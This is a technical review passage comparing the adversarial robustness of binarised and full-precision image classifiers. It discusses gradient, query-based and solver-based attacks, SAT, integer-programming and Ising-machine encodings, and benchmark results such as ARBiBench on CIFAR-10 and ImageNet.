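Two networks can have adversarial examples at the same distance and still differ in how much work it takes to find them. That work can be measured in gradient steps, queries to the network, computation per query, or the running time of a solver, a program that searches systematically through combinations of values. Binarising a network affects each of these differently, and a reduction in one can be offset by an increase in another.

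### Steps, queries and computation

Gradient attacks don't seem to need fewer steps against a BNN than against a full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan found a single FGSM step less effective against a ResNet-18 BNN than against its full-precision counterpart, even after rescaling the logits, which adds little time. With the same rescaling, 20 steps of PGD defeated both. Counting the steps needed to change each image's label would measure the cost directly.

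For an attacker who can't compute gradients, every query adds to the effort of finding an adversarial example. A score-based attack may waste some queries on a BNN, because the logits stay constant while the image remains inside one cell, so very small changes to the image can return the same scores. A decision-based attack doesn't have this disadvantage compared with attacking a full-precision network, whose label also stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. Benchmarks usually give each attack a fixed number of queries and measure how often it succeeds, rather than how many queries it needed.

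Querying a binarised neural network (BNN) can take less computation than querying a full-precision one, because a binary layer counts matching bits instead of multiplying. This helps only if the attacker runs a copy of the network with software or hardware built for binary arithmetic. Gradient attacks gain less, because their backward pass uses real numbers. The total time also depends on the number of queries. If a BNN runs seven times as fast but the attack needs ten times as many queries, the attack takes longer.

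### One unit as a set of constraints

A solver works from a description of the network as a set of constraints, so it needs neither gradients nor repeated queries. A binary unit is easy to describe this way because its output depends only on how many of its inputs match its weights.

Take a unit with three inputs, weights of +1, +1 and −1, and a threshold of zero. Let the bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ be 1 where the input is +1 and 0 where it is −1, and let y be the output bit. The inputs agree with their weights when b₁ is 1, b₂ is 1 and b₃ is 0, and the unit outputs +1 when at least two of these conditions hold:

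y = 1 exactly when b₁ + b₂ + (1 − b₃) ≥ 2.

| Agreements | Pre-activation | Output | Agreements in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | 00 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 01 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 10 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | 11 |

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. It either finds values that satisfy every clause or proves that no such values exist. Six clauses describe the three-input unit. Three of them, such as "b₁ is 0, or b₂ is 0, or y is 1", force y to be 1 when two inputs agree with their weights. The other three, such as "b₁ is 1, or b₂ is 1, or y is 0", force y to be 0 when two inputs disagree.

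Listing every combination is impractical for larger units. One with 100 inputs that needs 50 agreements would take about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) uses a running count instead. It adds a helper bit for each i and j, which is 1 if at least j of the first i inputs agree with their weights. Each helper bit depends only on input i and the helper bits for the first i − 1 inputs. The 100-input unit needs about 5,000 helper bits.

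The same unit can also be written as linear inequalities. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, took this approach, which lets the pixels keep their graded values. Here the pre-activation is a = 2b₁ + 2b₂ − 2b₃ − 1, which lies between −3 and 3, and two inequalities tie it to the output:

a ≤ 3y and a ≥ −3(1 − y).

If a is positive, the first inequality rules out y = 0. If a is negative, the second rules out y = 1.

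We turn the description of a network into an attack by adding constraints that keep the change to every pixel within the budget and give some wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If an exact solver proves that no solution exists, no attack within that budget can succeed on that image.

Many BNNs keep some layers in full precision, which a solver limited to true and false values cannot easily handle. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou, an existing verification program, to networks that mix binary and non-binary parts. Research on exact methods for BNNs continues, with papers such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025).

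### What a SAT solver could decide

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network that classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly. It had four hidden layers, one of 200 units and three of 100. Converting the pixels to bits before the first layer lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. They gave the solver 300 seconds for each of 200 correctly classified images. The formula for each image had, on average, about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

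The table shows how many of the 200 images the solver decided, either by finding an adversarial example or by proving that none existed. The last two columns are for a second network of the same design, trained on digits with photographic backgrounds:

| L∞ budget, in grey levels | MNIST, decided | With backgrounds, decided | With backgrounds, proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 (90%) | 191 | 138 |
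| 3 | 187 (93.5%) | 107 | 20 |
| 5 | 191 (95.5%) | 104 | 3 |

On plain MNIST, a larger budget made the solver's task slightly easier, probably because a single adversarial example ends the search. On the images with backgrounds, the number of undecided images rose from 9 to 93 when the budget increased from one grey level to three. A proof of safety has to exclude every combination of changes, and Narodytska and colleagues attribute the increase in undecided images to proofs that the solver could no longer finish in time.

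The solver took 77 to 80 seconds on average for the MNIST images it decided. To speed up the search, Narodytska and colleagues split the network in two. The solver first found a pattern of first-layer outputs that the pixels could produce, then checked whether the remaining layers could turn that pattern into a wrong label. If they couldn't, it worked out why and excluded every other pattern that would fail for the same reason. With a budget of one grey level, this cut the average time on MNIST from 77 to 34 seconds, although the solver decided nine fewer images. An integer-programming solver decided only 130. The experiments show that exact search is possible on a BNN of this size, but they included no full-precision networks, so they don't show that it takes less computation on a BNN.

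### Working backwards from the logits

Khalil and colleagues wanted to find the strongest attack, rather than only check whether one exists, so their integer program maximises the lead of a chosen wrong class over the predicted class. The program quickly becomes too slow as the network or the perturbation budget grows. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a budget of 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds per image on average. With 200 units per layer it took 777 seconds, and with larger budgets most runs reached the time limit of 1,800 seconds.

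Their faster method, IProp, splits the problem into one small integer program per layer and works back from the output:

1. It finds the ideal outputs of the last hidden layer. Each unit there feeds the logits of both the wrong class and the predicted class. If the two weights differ, either +1 or −1 helps the attacker.
2. It selects a few units that don't yet have their ideal output and adds them to the ones that do. These outputs become the targets.
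3. It looks for outputs of the layer before that would produce as many of the targets as possible. Among equally good answers, it prefers the one closest to the current outputs, because the pixels are more likely to be able to produce it. It repeats this step back to the first hidden layer.
4. It searches for pixel changes within the budget that produce as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
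5. It runs the altered image through the real network and keeps the changes only if the wrong class has gained on the predicted one. It then starts again from step 2.

Correcting every unit at once usually fails because a small change to the pixels can't change so many units in the last layer. IProp therefore starts with 5% of the layer's units and halves the number after every five rounds without progress. In networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, the solver finished each layer's problem in a few seconds.

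On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IProp changed the predicted labels of more images than iterative FGSM did in nearly every combination of network and perturbation budget that Khalil and colleagues tested. Iterative FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. IProp could be considerably more successful when it started from the result of five seconds of FGSM, so gradients were still of some use.

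FGSM probably fell behind here because of its substitute gradient. Khalil and colleagues varied a single input to a small BNN and compared its outputs with those of the smoothed network that supplies the gradient. The two behaved so differently that the gradient was a poor guide to which way to move. The large logits that weakened other attacks don't explain the result, because this version of FGSM followed the difference between two logits and didn't depend on a softmax probability that could round to 1. Khalil and colleagues didn't test PGD with random restarts or attack any full-precision networks. Their results show that a discrete search can find adversarial examples that a simple gradient attack misses, but not that a BNN takes less computation to attack than a full-precision network.

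### Annealing machines

In 2026, two groups reformulated the search for adversarial examples for Ising machines. An Ising machine searches for the values of many two-valued variables, called spins, that give the lowest energy, where the energy is a sum of terms that each involve at most two spins. The machine can't enforce a constraint directly, so the constraint has to be expressed as a penalty that is zero only when the constraint holds.

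For the three-input unit, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 where an input agrees with its weight and 0 otherwise. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, use the penalty

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 2y − h)²,

where h is a helper bit. The last column of the table for this unit shows why it works. When we write the number of agreements in binary, the left digit is the output y and the right digit is h, so the penalty is zero only if y is correct. The full energy adds up the penalties for the whole network and the number of pixels the attacker flips.

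So far, this works only for very small networks. The largest one that Singh and colleagues tried took a full MNIST image and classified 66% of digits correctly. It had a single hidden layer of seven units, compared with 500 hidden units in Narodytska and colleagues' network. The attack could flip up to 128 pixels, and finding it meant solving a problem with 2,235 variables and about a million constraints. One of the heuristic solvers, the Free Energy Machine, found a solution that satisfied every constraint, and the altered image fooled the network.

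Singh and colleagues ran a smaller problem, with 113 variables and 1,273 constraints, on specialised hardware. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip designed for such problems, solved it in 0.37 seconds, while Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, took 61 seconds. D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied only 356 of the constraints at best. Its hardware connects each variable directly to only a few others, whereas the BNN problem links many variables to one another.

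Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, designed a memory chip that anneals using its own electrical noise. Their largest problem had 1,066 spins. The chip didn't have to satisfy every constraint, because they could take the pixel changes from an imperfect solution and confirm an adversarial example by running the altered image through the BNN. For the largest network, this method gave 1,510 successful attacks on one digit and 438 on the other, while simulated annealing on an ordinary processor gave 484 and 1,110.

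Vadlamani and colleagues report a 178-fold speedup, but they projected it from an earlier chip and compared it with simulated annealing, not a SAT solver. Their networks also performed badly, even though they only had to tell two digits apart. One was right 16% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. Both groups describe their work as robustness verification, but when a heuristic search finds no adversarial example for an image, that doesn't prove none exists.

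### BNNs and full-precision networks compared

Solver time is the measure that has been compared directly on matched networks. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built a SAT solver that handles counts directly instead of translating them into clauses. In the three-input unit, for example, if y is 0 and b₁ is 1, the solver can immediately set b₂ to 0 and b₃ to 1, because a second agreement would make y equal to 1. On the same BNNs, their solver was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times as fast as the alternatives they tested.

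They then compared BNNs with full-precision networks of the same two convolutional designs. Both groups had adversarial training. The times are averages per image, and accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the solver proves safe:

| Data and L∞ budget | Design | Time, BNN | Time, full precision | Accuracy, BNN | Accuracy, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
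| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 0.11 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% | 80.7–81.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 0.12 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6–83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% | 45.9–47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 0.18 s | 366 s | 30.5% | 41.4–51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% | 20.3–22.7% |
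| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 0.18 s | 422 s | 22.6% | 19.8–25.2% |

The solver decided every image for the BNNs. For the full-precision networks, some images were still undecided after 120 seconds of solving. The upper end of each range is the value if all of these images are safe.

Exact search was between 338 and 2,441 times as fast on the BNNs as on the full-precision networks. Jia and Rinard took the full-precision figures from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* rather than rerunning those networks, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from hardware alone. Much of it comes from preparing the constraints, which took 156.7 of the 157 seconds for the large full-precision network on MNIST at 0.1. A BNN's constraints can be built in a single pass through its weights.

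The two groups of networks had the same architecture but differed in more than binarisation. Between 85% and 98% of the BNNs' weights were zero, so their weights had three possible values instead of two. The BNNs also rounded each pixel in steps slightly wider than twice the largest budget. A pixel could therefore cross at most one rounding threshold within the budget, so the solver had at most one yes-or-no choice per pixel. Such coarse rounding also removes many small changes before they reach the first layer.

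Training affected the solver's speed even more. Jia and Rinard spread the zero weights evenly across the layers and penalised high thresholds, so that a few active inputs were enough to settle a unit's output. Without the penalty, the solver couldn't determine within an hour per image whether the large networks had an adversarial example for 65% to 78% of 40 sampled MNIST images. With both methods, it took less than a second on average. Accuracy on unaltered MNIST images fell by two to three percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 the large network's fell from 53.9% to 35.2%. Binary arithmetic alone therefore doesn't make exact search fast, and an attacker can't expect a target network to have been trained this way.

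Where exact search is feasible, it can find far more adversarial examples than gradient steps do. Jia and Rinard trained a small MNIST network to resist changes of 0.1 and tested it against changes of 0.3. Its accuracy was 70.7% after 100 steps of PGD, but the solver showed that its true adversarial accuracy was about 25.5%, so PGD had missed an adversarial example for 45% of the test images. The solver took less than 0.1 seconds per image. Jia and Rinard don't mention rescaling the logits, which might have helped PGD find some of the examples it missed.

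### A fast search doesn't mean a close example

The structure that speeds up a solver's search for an adversarial example also speeds up its proof that none exists, so fast exact search helps the defender as well as the attacker. Jia and Rinard trained one network, the large CIFAR-10 network, partly on adversarial examples that their solver found for images on which PGD had failed to find any. This raised the network's exact accuracy at 8/255 from 20.1% to 22.6%.

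Solver time also says nothing about how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Two of the small MNIST networks differed only in the budget used in training, and Jia and Rinard tested both at 0.3:

| Training budget | Average solving time | Exact adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0713 s | 25.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.0006 s | 66.4% |

The solver was more than 100 times as fast on the network that was harder to fool. Jia and Rinard suggest that a robust network is less sensitive to changes in its input, which lets the solver learn simpler rules about how the network's units relate.

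The exact accuracies are a better guide to distance than the times, because they depend on how many images have an adversarial example within the budget. The BNN's accuracy was lower in six of the eight comparisons, and the other two are unresolved because some images were undecided. Part of this gap arises because the BNNs also classified fewer unaltered images correctly. Among the images that the small CIFAR-10 networks classified correctly, 56% were safe at 2/255 for the BNN and at least 75% for the full-precision network. At 8/255, 50% were safe for the BNN and between 50% and 56% for the full-precision network. With the large design at 8/255, the BNN had the higher share, at 64% against at most 59%, although the full-precision result covers only the first 1,000 test images.

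## What the benchmarks measured

Exact search works only on small networks, so comparisons of larger ones rely on attacks that can miss adversarial examples. In the broadest comparison, ARBiBench, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in full precision and with seven binarisation methods, then attacked all eight networks. Under white-box attack, the binarised networks were less robust than the full-precision network on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet. Either result may be misleading if the attacks worked poorly on the networks that appeared more robust.

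### How ARBiBench scores a network

The seven methods are BinaryNet (the original method of Courbariaux and colleagues), XNOR-Net, DoReFa, Bi-Real Net, XNOR-Net++, ReActNet and ReCU. They differ mainly in their scaling factors and in the gradient they use in place of the sign function's. Four of the ten attacks are white-box (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner), three are score-based, two are decision-based and one is a transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues ran the white-box attacks on the whole test set and the black-box attacks on 500 images. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 images for every attack.

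Each network's score is its adversarial accuracy divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. A network that classifies 60% of images correctly before an attack and 15% afterwards scores 25%. The division has little effect on the comparison between networks on CIFAR-10, where the full-precision network had an accuracy of 93.7% and the BNNs between 90.3% and 91.7%. On ImageNet, the full-precision network had an accuracy of 69.3% and the BNNs between 54.4% and 60.1%, so the division could favour the BNNs. The images that a less accurate network gets right are probably the easier ones, which may also be harder to attack.

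The overall score is the average over a group of attacks. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, but every failed attack included in the average makes the network look more robust.

### Opposite results on two datasets

On CIFAR-10, the attack budgets were 0.03 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, white-box attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03 reduced the BNNs' accuracy to zero, so Zhao and colleagues compared the networks at 0.003. That is about three quarters of a grey level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. They kept the L2 budget at 0.5, but an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same L2 change, spread evenly, shifts each value by a third of a grey level instead of 2.3.

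The table gives the normalised accuracies, with the range over the seven BNNs:

| White-box attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, BNNs | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 56.7% | 14.5–43.6% | 14.0% | 22.0–47.7% |
| PGD, L∞ | 7.9% | 0.0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 37.0% | 1.4–15.2% | 21.9% | 44.3–60.0% |
| PGD, L2 | 25.2% | 1.0–15.6% | 6.2% | 16.6–50.5% |
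| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 34.1% | 6.6–24.9% | 26.6% | 39.9–68.2% |
| Average | 32.16% | 6.08–20.77% | 14.22% | 27.09–50.54% |

Every BNN scored below the full-precision network under all five attacks on CIFAR-10, and above it under all five on ImageNet. The BNNs still lead under all five attacks on ImageNet if we undo the normalisation by multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD, the full-precision network classified about 1.7% of all images correctly, the weakest BNN 3.1% and BinaryNet 14.3%.

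The low scores are more certain than the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the BNNs had an adversarial example within 0.03 of nearly every image. The full-precision network's higher scores are upper limits on its accuracy under attack, and some are clearly too high. FGSM and DeepFool left it with 56.7% and 37.0% accuracy at a budget where PGD left 7.9%. Even PGD probably missed some examples, since Gupta and Ajanthan's version reduced a full-precision ResNet-18 to 0.00% at almost the same budget. Under the strongest L∞ attack on each network, the full-precision network keeps 7.1% and the BNNs keep between 0% and 3.5%, a gap of 4 to 7 points, compared with 11 to 26 in the averages.

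The order of the networks on CIFAR-10 is more reliable than the size of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues varied the budget, the only BNN to do better than the full-precision network was XNOR-Net, under the Carlini-Wagner attack with small L2 budgets. A substitute gradient is also more likely to hamper an attack on a BNN than one on a full-precision network, so poor attacks are unlikely to explain the BNNs' weakness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the networks with substitute gradients did better, so poor attacks could explain their advantage.

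The BNNs also differed a good deal from one another. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies on unaltered images were within 1.5 points of each other, but XNOR-Net++ had a white-box score of 20.77%, while ReCU, the most recent method, had 6.08%. On ImageNet, XNOR-Net++ fell to second-last place and BinaryNet came first. A result for one binarisation method may therefore not hold for another, or even for the same method on a different dataset.

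### Black-box attacks

Zhao and colleagues conclude that BNNs are consistently more robust under black-box attack, but their figures don't support this. The L∞ budget is 0.03 on both datasets:

| Black-box attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, BNNs | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA (scores) | 58.5% | 51.5–57.6% | 32.2% | 48.1–58.5% |
| NAttack (scores) | 7.1% | 1.3–15.9% | 0.3% | 1.5–5.4% |
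| Square (scores) | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Boundary (labels) | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |
| Evolutionary (labels) | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

NAttack learns a distribution of perturbations to the image that are likely to fool the network. Square alters random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. The Boundary and Evolutionary attacks use only the network's predicted labels. Boundary starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Evolutionary uses an evolution strategy to query the network more efficiently.

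On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network averaged 27.92% over the three score-based attacks. Five of the seven BNNs scored lower, between 24.05% and 25.83%, while ReCU (28.97%) and ReActNet (32.56%) scored higher. With 500 test images, chance can easily shift a score by two points, so most of these differences mean little. On ImageNet, all seven BNNs averaged more than the full-precision network, mostly because of SPSA, the weakest of the three attacks. Under the Boundary attack on ImageNet, all seven scored 7 to 13 points below the full-precision network.

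The BNNs' largest lead, of 30 to 44 points, comes from the Evolutionary attack and mostly reflects failed searches. On ImageNet, this attack left the BNNs with 79% to 84% accuracy, while white-box attacks with the same budget reduced it to zero. On CIFAR-10 it left at least 78.5%, while PGD left at most 4.6%. Most of the images that survived therefore had an adversarial example within the budget, but the search hadn't found it after 10,000 queries. The choice of norm may add to the failures. The Boundary attack was designed to reduce the L2 distance, so it can end close to the original in L2 and still change one pixel by more than 0.03.

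The scores do show that some searches for adversarial examples are harder against a BNN. If an attacker sees only labels and uses the better of the two decision-based attacks, the full-precision ImageNet network keeps 49.5% and the BNNs keep between 66.6% and 71.9%. An attacker who also sees the class scores can use NAttack or Square, and then no ImageNet network keeps more than about 5%.

### Transfer between binary and full-precision networks

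Zhao and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made on one network also fool others. They used SI-NI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM designed to produce examples that transfer in this way. On CIFAR-10, examples made on one BNN usually fooled the other BNNs and severely reduced the full-precision network's accuracy. Examples made on the full-precision network were much less effective against the BNNs. ReActNet and ReCU, the two BNNs most vulnerable to white-box attack, produced the examples that transferred best. On ImageNet, examples again transferred well among BNNs, but poorly between BNNs and the full-precision network.

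Zhao and colleagues infer that different BNNs learn similar features on ImageNet, and that these differ from the features a full-precision network learns. An attacker targeting a BNN would therefore do better to train another BNN as the substitute. A test that transfers examples only from a full-precision network would make a BNN look more robust than it is.

Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks of different precision outside ARBiBench. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) summarises an earlier study in which the same group, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, found little transfer among quantised and full-precision networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Universal perturbations, which add one fixed change to every image, seemed the most promising way to improve transfer.

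### Images per class, resolution and width

Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-10 to find out why the two datasets gave opposite results. It has ten broad categories, such as fish, birds and snakes, each made by merging five ImageNet categories. They trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and a BinaryNet version on ImageNet-10 and attacked both with PGD. The three tests below therefore cover one binarisation method and one attack.

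The first test varied the number of training images per category. With 6,000, about as many as in CIFAR-10, the full-precision network was more robust. As the number fell to 3,000 and then to 1,200, about as many as in ImageNet, the BNN overtook it. The categories, resolution and architecture stayed the same, but the total number of images fell along with the number per category. ImageNet helps to separate these two factors, because it has fewer images per category than CIFAR-10 but about 20 times as many in total. If the total were the cause, the BNN should have done worse on ImageNet. The length of training could also have contributed, since the same number of passes through a smaller dataset gives a network fewer weight updates.

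The full-precision network was more robust at all three resolutions tested (224 × 224, 128 × 128 and 32 × 32 pixels), with the largest gap at 128 × 128. This is the cleanest of the three tests because it changes only the resolution and keeps the labels and the amount of data the same. Resolution is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, although it might still matter when images are scarce.

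Zhao and colleagues couldn't test the number of categories directly, because too few ImageNet categories have 6,000 images. They made both networks narrower instead, reasoning that too many categories and too few channels both leave a network short of capacity. At a quarter of the original width the two networks were almost equally robust, and at an eighth the BNN was more robust. This shows an effect of width, but it is an assumption that adding categories would have the same effect. The order can change because the BNN becomes more robust or because the full-precision network becomes less so, and these have different practical implications.

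### Information bottlenecks and concentrated regions

In a later journal version of the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues extended the tests to several architectures. They again found BNNs weaker on small datasets and stronger on large ones, and they use information bottleneck theory to argue that the amount of data and the network's capacity together determine a BNN's robustness. In this theory, a good internal representation T of an input X keeps what helps to predict the label Y and discards the rest. Training should therefore make

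I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

as small as possible. Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much weight the prediction gets.

Binary activations limit the first term, because n sign units can pass on at most n bits, while n 32-bit floating-point numbers could in principle carry 32n. Overfitting may connect this limit to the results. With few images per class, a large network can learn incidental details that separate the training images but that an attacker can easily change. A BNN has less room for such details. With many images per class, the same limit might make it lose details that would have kept the classes apart.

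But the limit is very loose. Telling 1,000 classes apart takes about 10 bits, while a layer with 512 sign units can pass on up to 512 bits. Shortcuts that carry real numbers, as in some binarised ResNets, raise the limit further. If the theory is right, training must lead BNNs to use much less than the limit. A direct test would estimate I(X;T) in each network and check whether the estimate predicts which one withstands a strong attack.

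Zhao and colleagues explain the black-box results differently, using an idea from *BreakingBED*. Vemparala and colleagues drew class activation maps for that study, which are heat maps showing how much each part of an image contributes to the predicted class. They calculated the maps from the last convolutional layer and the weights of the final layer. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a car, three quarters of the pixels had a heat below 184 out of 255 in a full-precision ResNet-56, and below 98 in its XNOR-Net version. BNNs thus seem to rely on smaller regions, which an attacker without gradients is less likely to hit by chance. Zhao and colleagues saw the same concentration in all seven BNNs on ImageNet, and a weaker concentration on CIFAR-10.

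This explanation doesn't fit the attacks very well. SPSA and NAttack change the whole image, so they don't need to find the important region first. On ImageNet, where the regions were most concentrated, the Boundary attack was more successful against the BNNs than against the full-precision network. Also, the heat maps show which parts of an image support the prediction, and these may not be the pixels that are easiest to exploit. If concentration does protect BNNs, a black-box attack confined to the region highlighted by the heat map should work about as well on them as on full-precision networks.

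### Could gradient masking explain the ImageNet result?

The evidence suggests that the BNNs' apparent strength on ImageNet was not just due to PGD working badly on them. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no gradient masking in binarised ImageNet networks with a full-precision last layer and scaling factors. Zhao and colleagues' results also lack the plainest signs of masking, since PGD was more effective than FGSM on every network and raising the L∞ budget to 0.03 reduced the BNNs' accuracy to zero. Large logits seem unlikely to be a problem too, because networks that misclassify 40% to 46% of unaltered images are probably less often certain of their predictions.

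Gradients could still be partly masked. A roughly correct direction may be enough with a budget of 0.03, but an attack at 0.003 needs a more accurate one, and a substitute gradient may be too inaccurate to provide it. BinaryNet's result is the most suspect because its score is by far the highest and Gupta and Ajanthan's remark doesn't cover networks without scaling factors. The other BNNs score between 27% and 37%, still about twice the full-precision network's 14%.

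The Carlini-Wagner attack missed some nearby adversarial examples. With an L2 budget of 0.5, it left BinaryNet with 68.2% accuracy, while PGD left it with 50.5%, so Carlini-Wagner missed an example for at least 17.7% of the images. This failure isn't specific to binary networks, because the attack also left the full-precision network with 26.6% accuracy, against 6.2% for PGD. The obvious next test would be an attack that rescales the logits, which none of the ten attacks in the benchmark does. A gradient-free attack at 0.003, or a transfer attack from one BNN to another at that budget, would also help.

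The nearest thing to such a test used networks with at least 2 bits. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, attacked ResNet-18 on ImageNet with FGSM, three kinds of PGD and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble, which combines gradient attacks with the gradient-free Square attack. An image counted as safe only if every attack failed, so a weak attack couldn't raise the result. The table gives the share of safe images at the smallest budget for three quantisation methods:

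| Bits | DoReFa | PACT | LSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.55% | training failed | 3.73% |
| 4 | 2.86% | 4.03% | 1.78% |
| 6 | 1.11% | 1.94% | 1.49% |
| 8 | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1.36% |

The full-precision network kept 1.30%, although it was more accurate than the 2-bit networks on unaltered images (71.1%, against 62.3% and 66.0%). Low precision therefore still had a small advantage under a much stronger set of attacks than ARBiBench used. At larger budgets every network fell to zero. Xiao and colleagues also found that LSQ networks did well under FGSM and PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack, so some of their apparent robustness came from adversarial examples that the simpler attacks missed. The study overlaps with *RobustMQ*, which came from largely the same group, so the two aren't independent evidence.

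The ImageNet advantage is probably real when perturbations are limited to less than one grey level, but its size is uncertain. Such an advantage would fit the idea that rounding activations removes very small changes.

### Earlier tests that favoured binary networks

Before ARBiBench, two studies had concluded that BNNs were more resilient. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, used only white-box FGSM. On CIFAR-10, their binary AlexNet lost less accuracy than the full-precision one up to a budget of 2/255. At larger budgets it did worse:

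| Network | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.9% | 38.6% |
| Full precision | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |

Normalising the results doesn't change this order. At 8/255 the BNN kept 68% of its accuracy and the full-precision network kept 71%. Both would almost certainly have lost far more under PGD. On CIFAR-100, an XNOR-Net version of a small ResNet was more accurate than the full-precision version under attacks with the same budgets. Panda and colleagues conclude that binary networks are intrinsically more robust, though only slightly.

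Widening the networks favoured the BNN in Panda and colleagues' MNIST results, whereas narrowing them did in ARBiBench's ImageNet-10 results. With four hidden layers of 600 units, the full-precision MNIST network was more robust from ε = 0.2 upwards. With 6,144 units per layer, the BNN was ahead, at 56.1% against 38.5% for ε = 0.2. The two studies used different datasets, architectures and attacks. Wider binary layers may produce larger logits, which weaken attacks that take a single gradient step. Panda and colleagues attribute the improvement to a wider range of activations and didn't test for gradient masking.

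Their largest gains came from rounding the pixels to four levels before the first layer. The BNN's accuracy was then 80% at both 8/255 and 16/255 and 36.7% at 32/255, compared with 79.1%, 79.3% and 39.6% for the full-precision network. We would expect this sudden drop if they added the perturbation to pixels that they had already rounded. The four levels are 32, 96, 160 and 224, so a change of less than 32 can't push a rounded pixel to the next level. An attacker who alters the original photograph has an easier task, because raising a pixel from 62 to 66 moves it past the threshold at 64, and the network then receives 96 instead of 32. The high accuracies may therefore depend on whether the attacker can alter the image before it is rounded.

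Vemparala and colleagues (2021) used more attacks and more steps to compare full-precision ResNets with XNOR-Net and ABC-Net, which approximates each full-precision layer with one or more binary copies of its weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, they ran PGD with a budget of 2 and counted the steps until accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. This took at most 5 steps for a full-precision ResNet-20, about 20 for XNOR-Net, and between 20 and 60 for ABC-Net. The accuracy of the XNOR-Net version of ResNet-56 never fell to 10%.

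These counts measure how many steps an attack takes to find an adversarial example, not how much it has to change the input. They suggest that ordinary PGD needs more steps against some BNNs. The Carlini-Wagner attack broke every network quickly, including the one that withstood PGD. That alone doesn't prove that PGD missed examples, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes and could have made larger ones. But Vemparala and colleagues point out that the straight-through estimator makes white-box attacks on BNNs harder, which is a reason to suspect that PGD did miss some.

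On ImageNet they stopped PGD after at most five steps. The table gives ordinary accuracy, not normalised, at a strength of 0.1:

| ResNet-18 version | Unaltered | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.0% | 17.9% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| ABC-Net, three copies | 59.8% | 23.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% | 15.1% |

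XNOR-Net was behind the full-precision network after two steps but ahead after five. All three networks were still losing accuracy when the attack stopped. At a strength of 0.5, XNOR-Net lost about half its remaining accuracy with each step and ended at 0.8%. XNOR-Net had no such advantage under FGSM. At FGSM's lowest strength, 2, the full-precision ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 12.8% (19% of its original accuracy) and XNOR-Net kept 7.6% (15% of its original).

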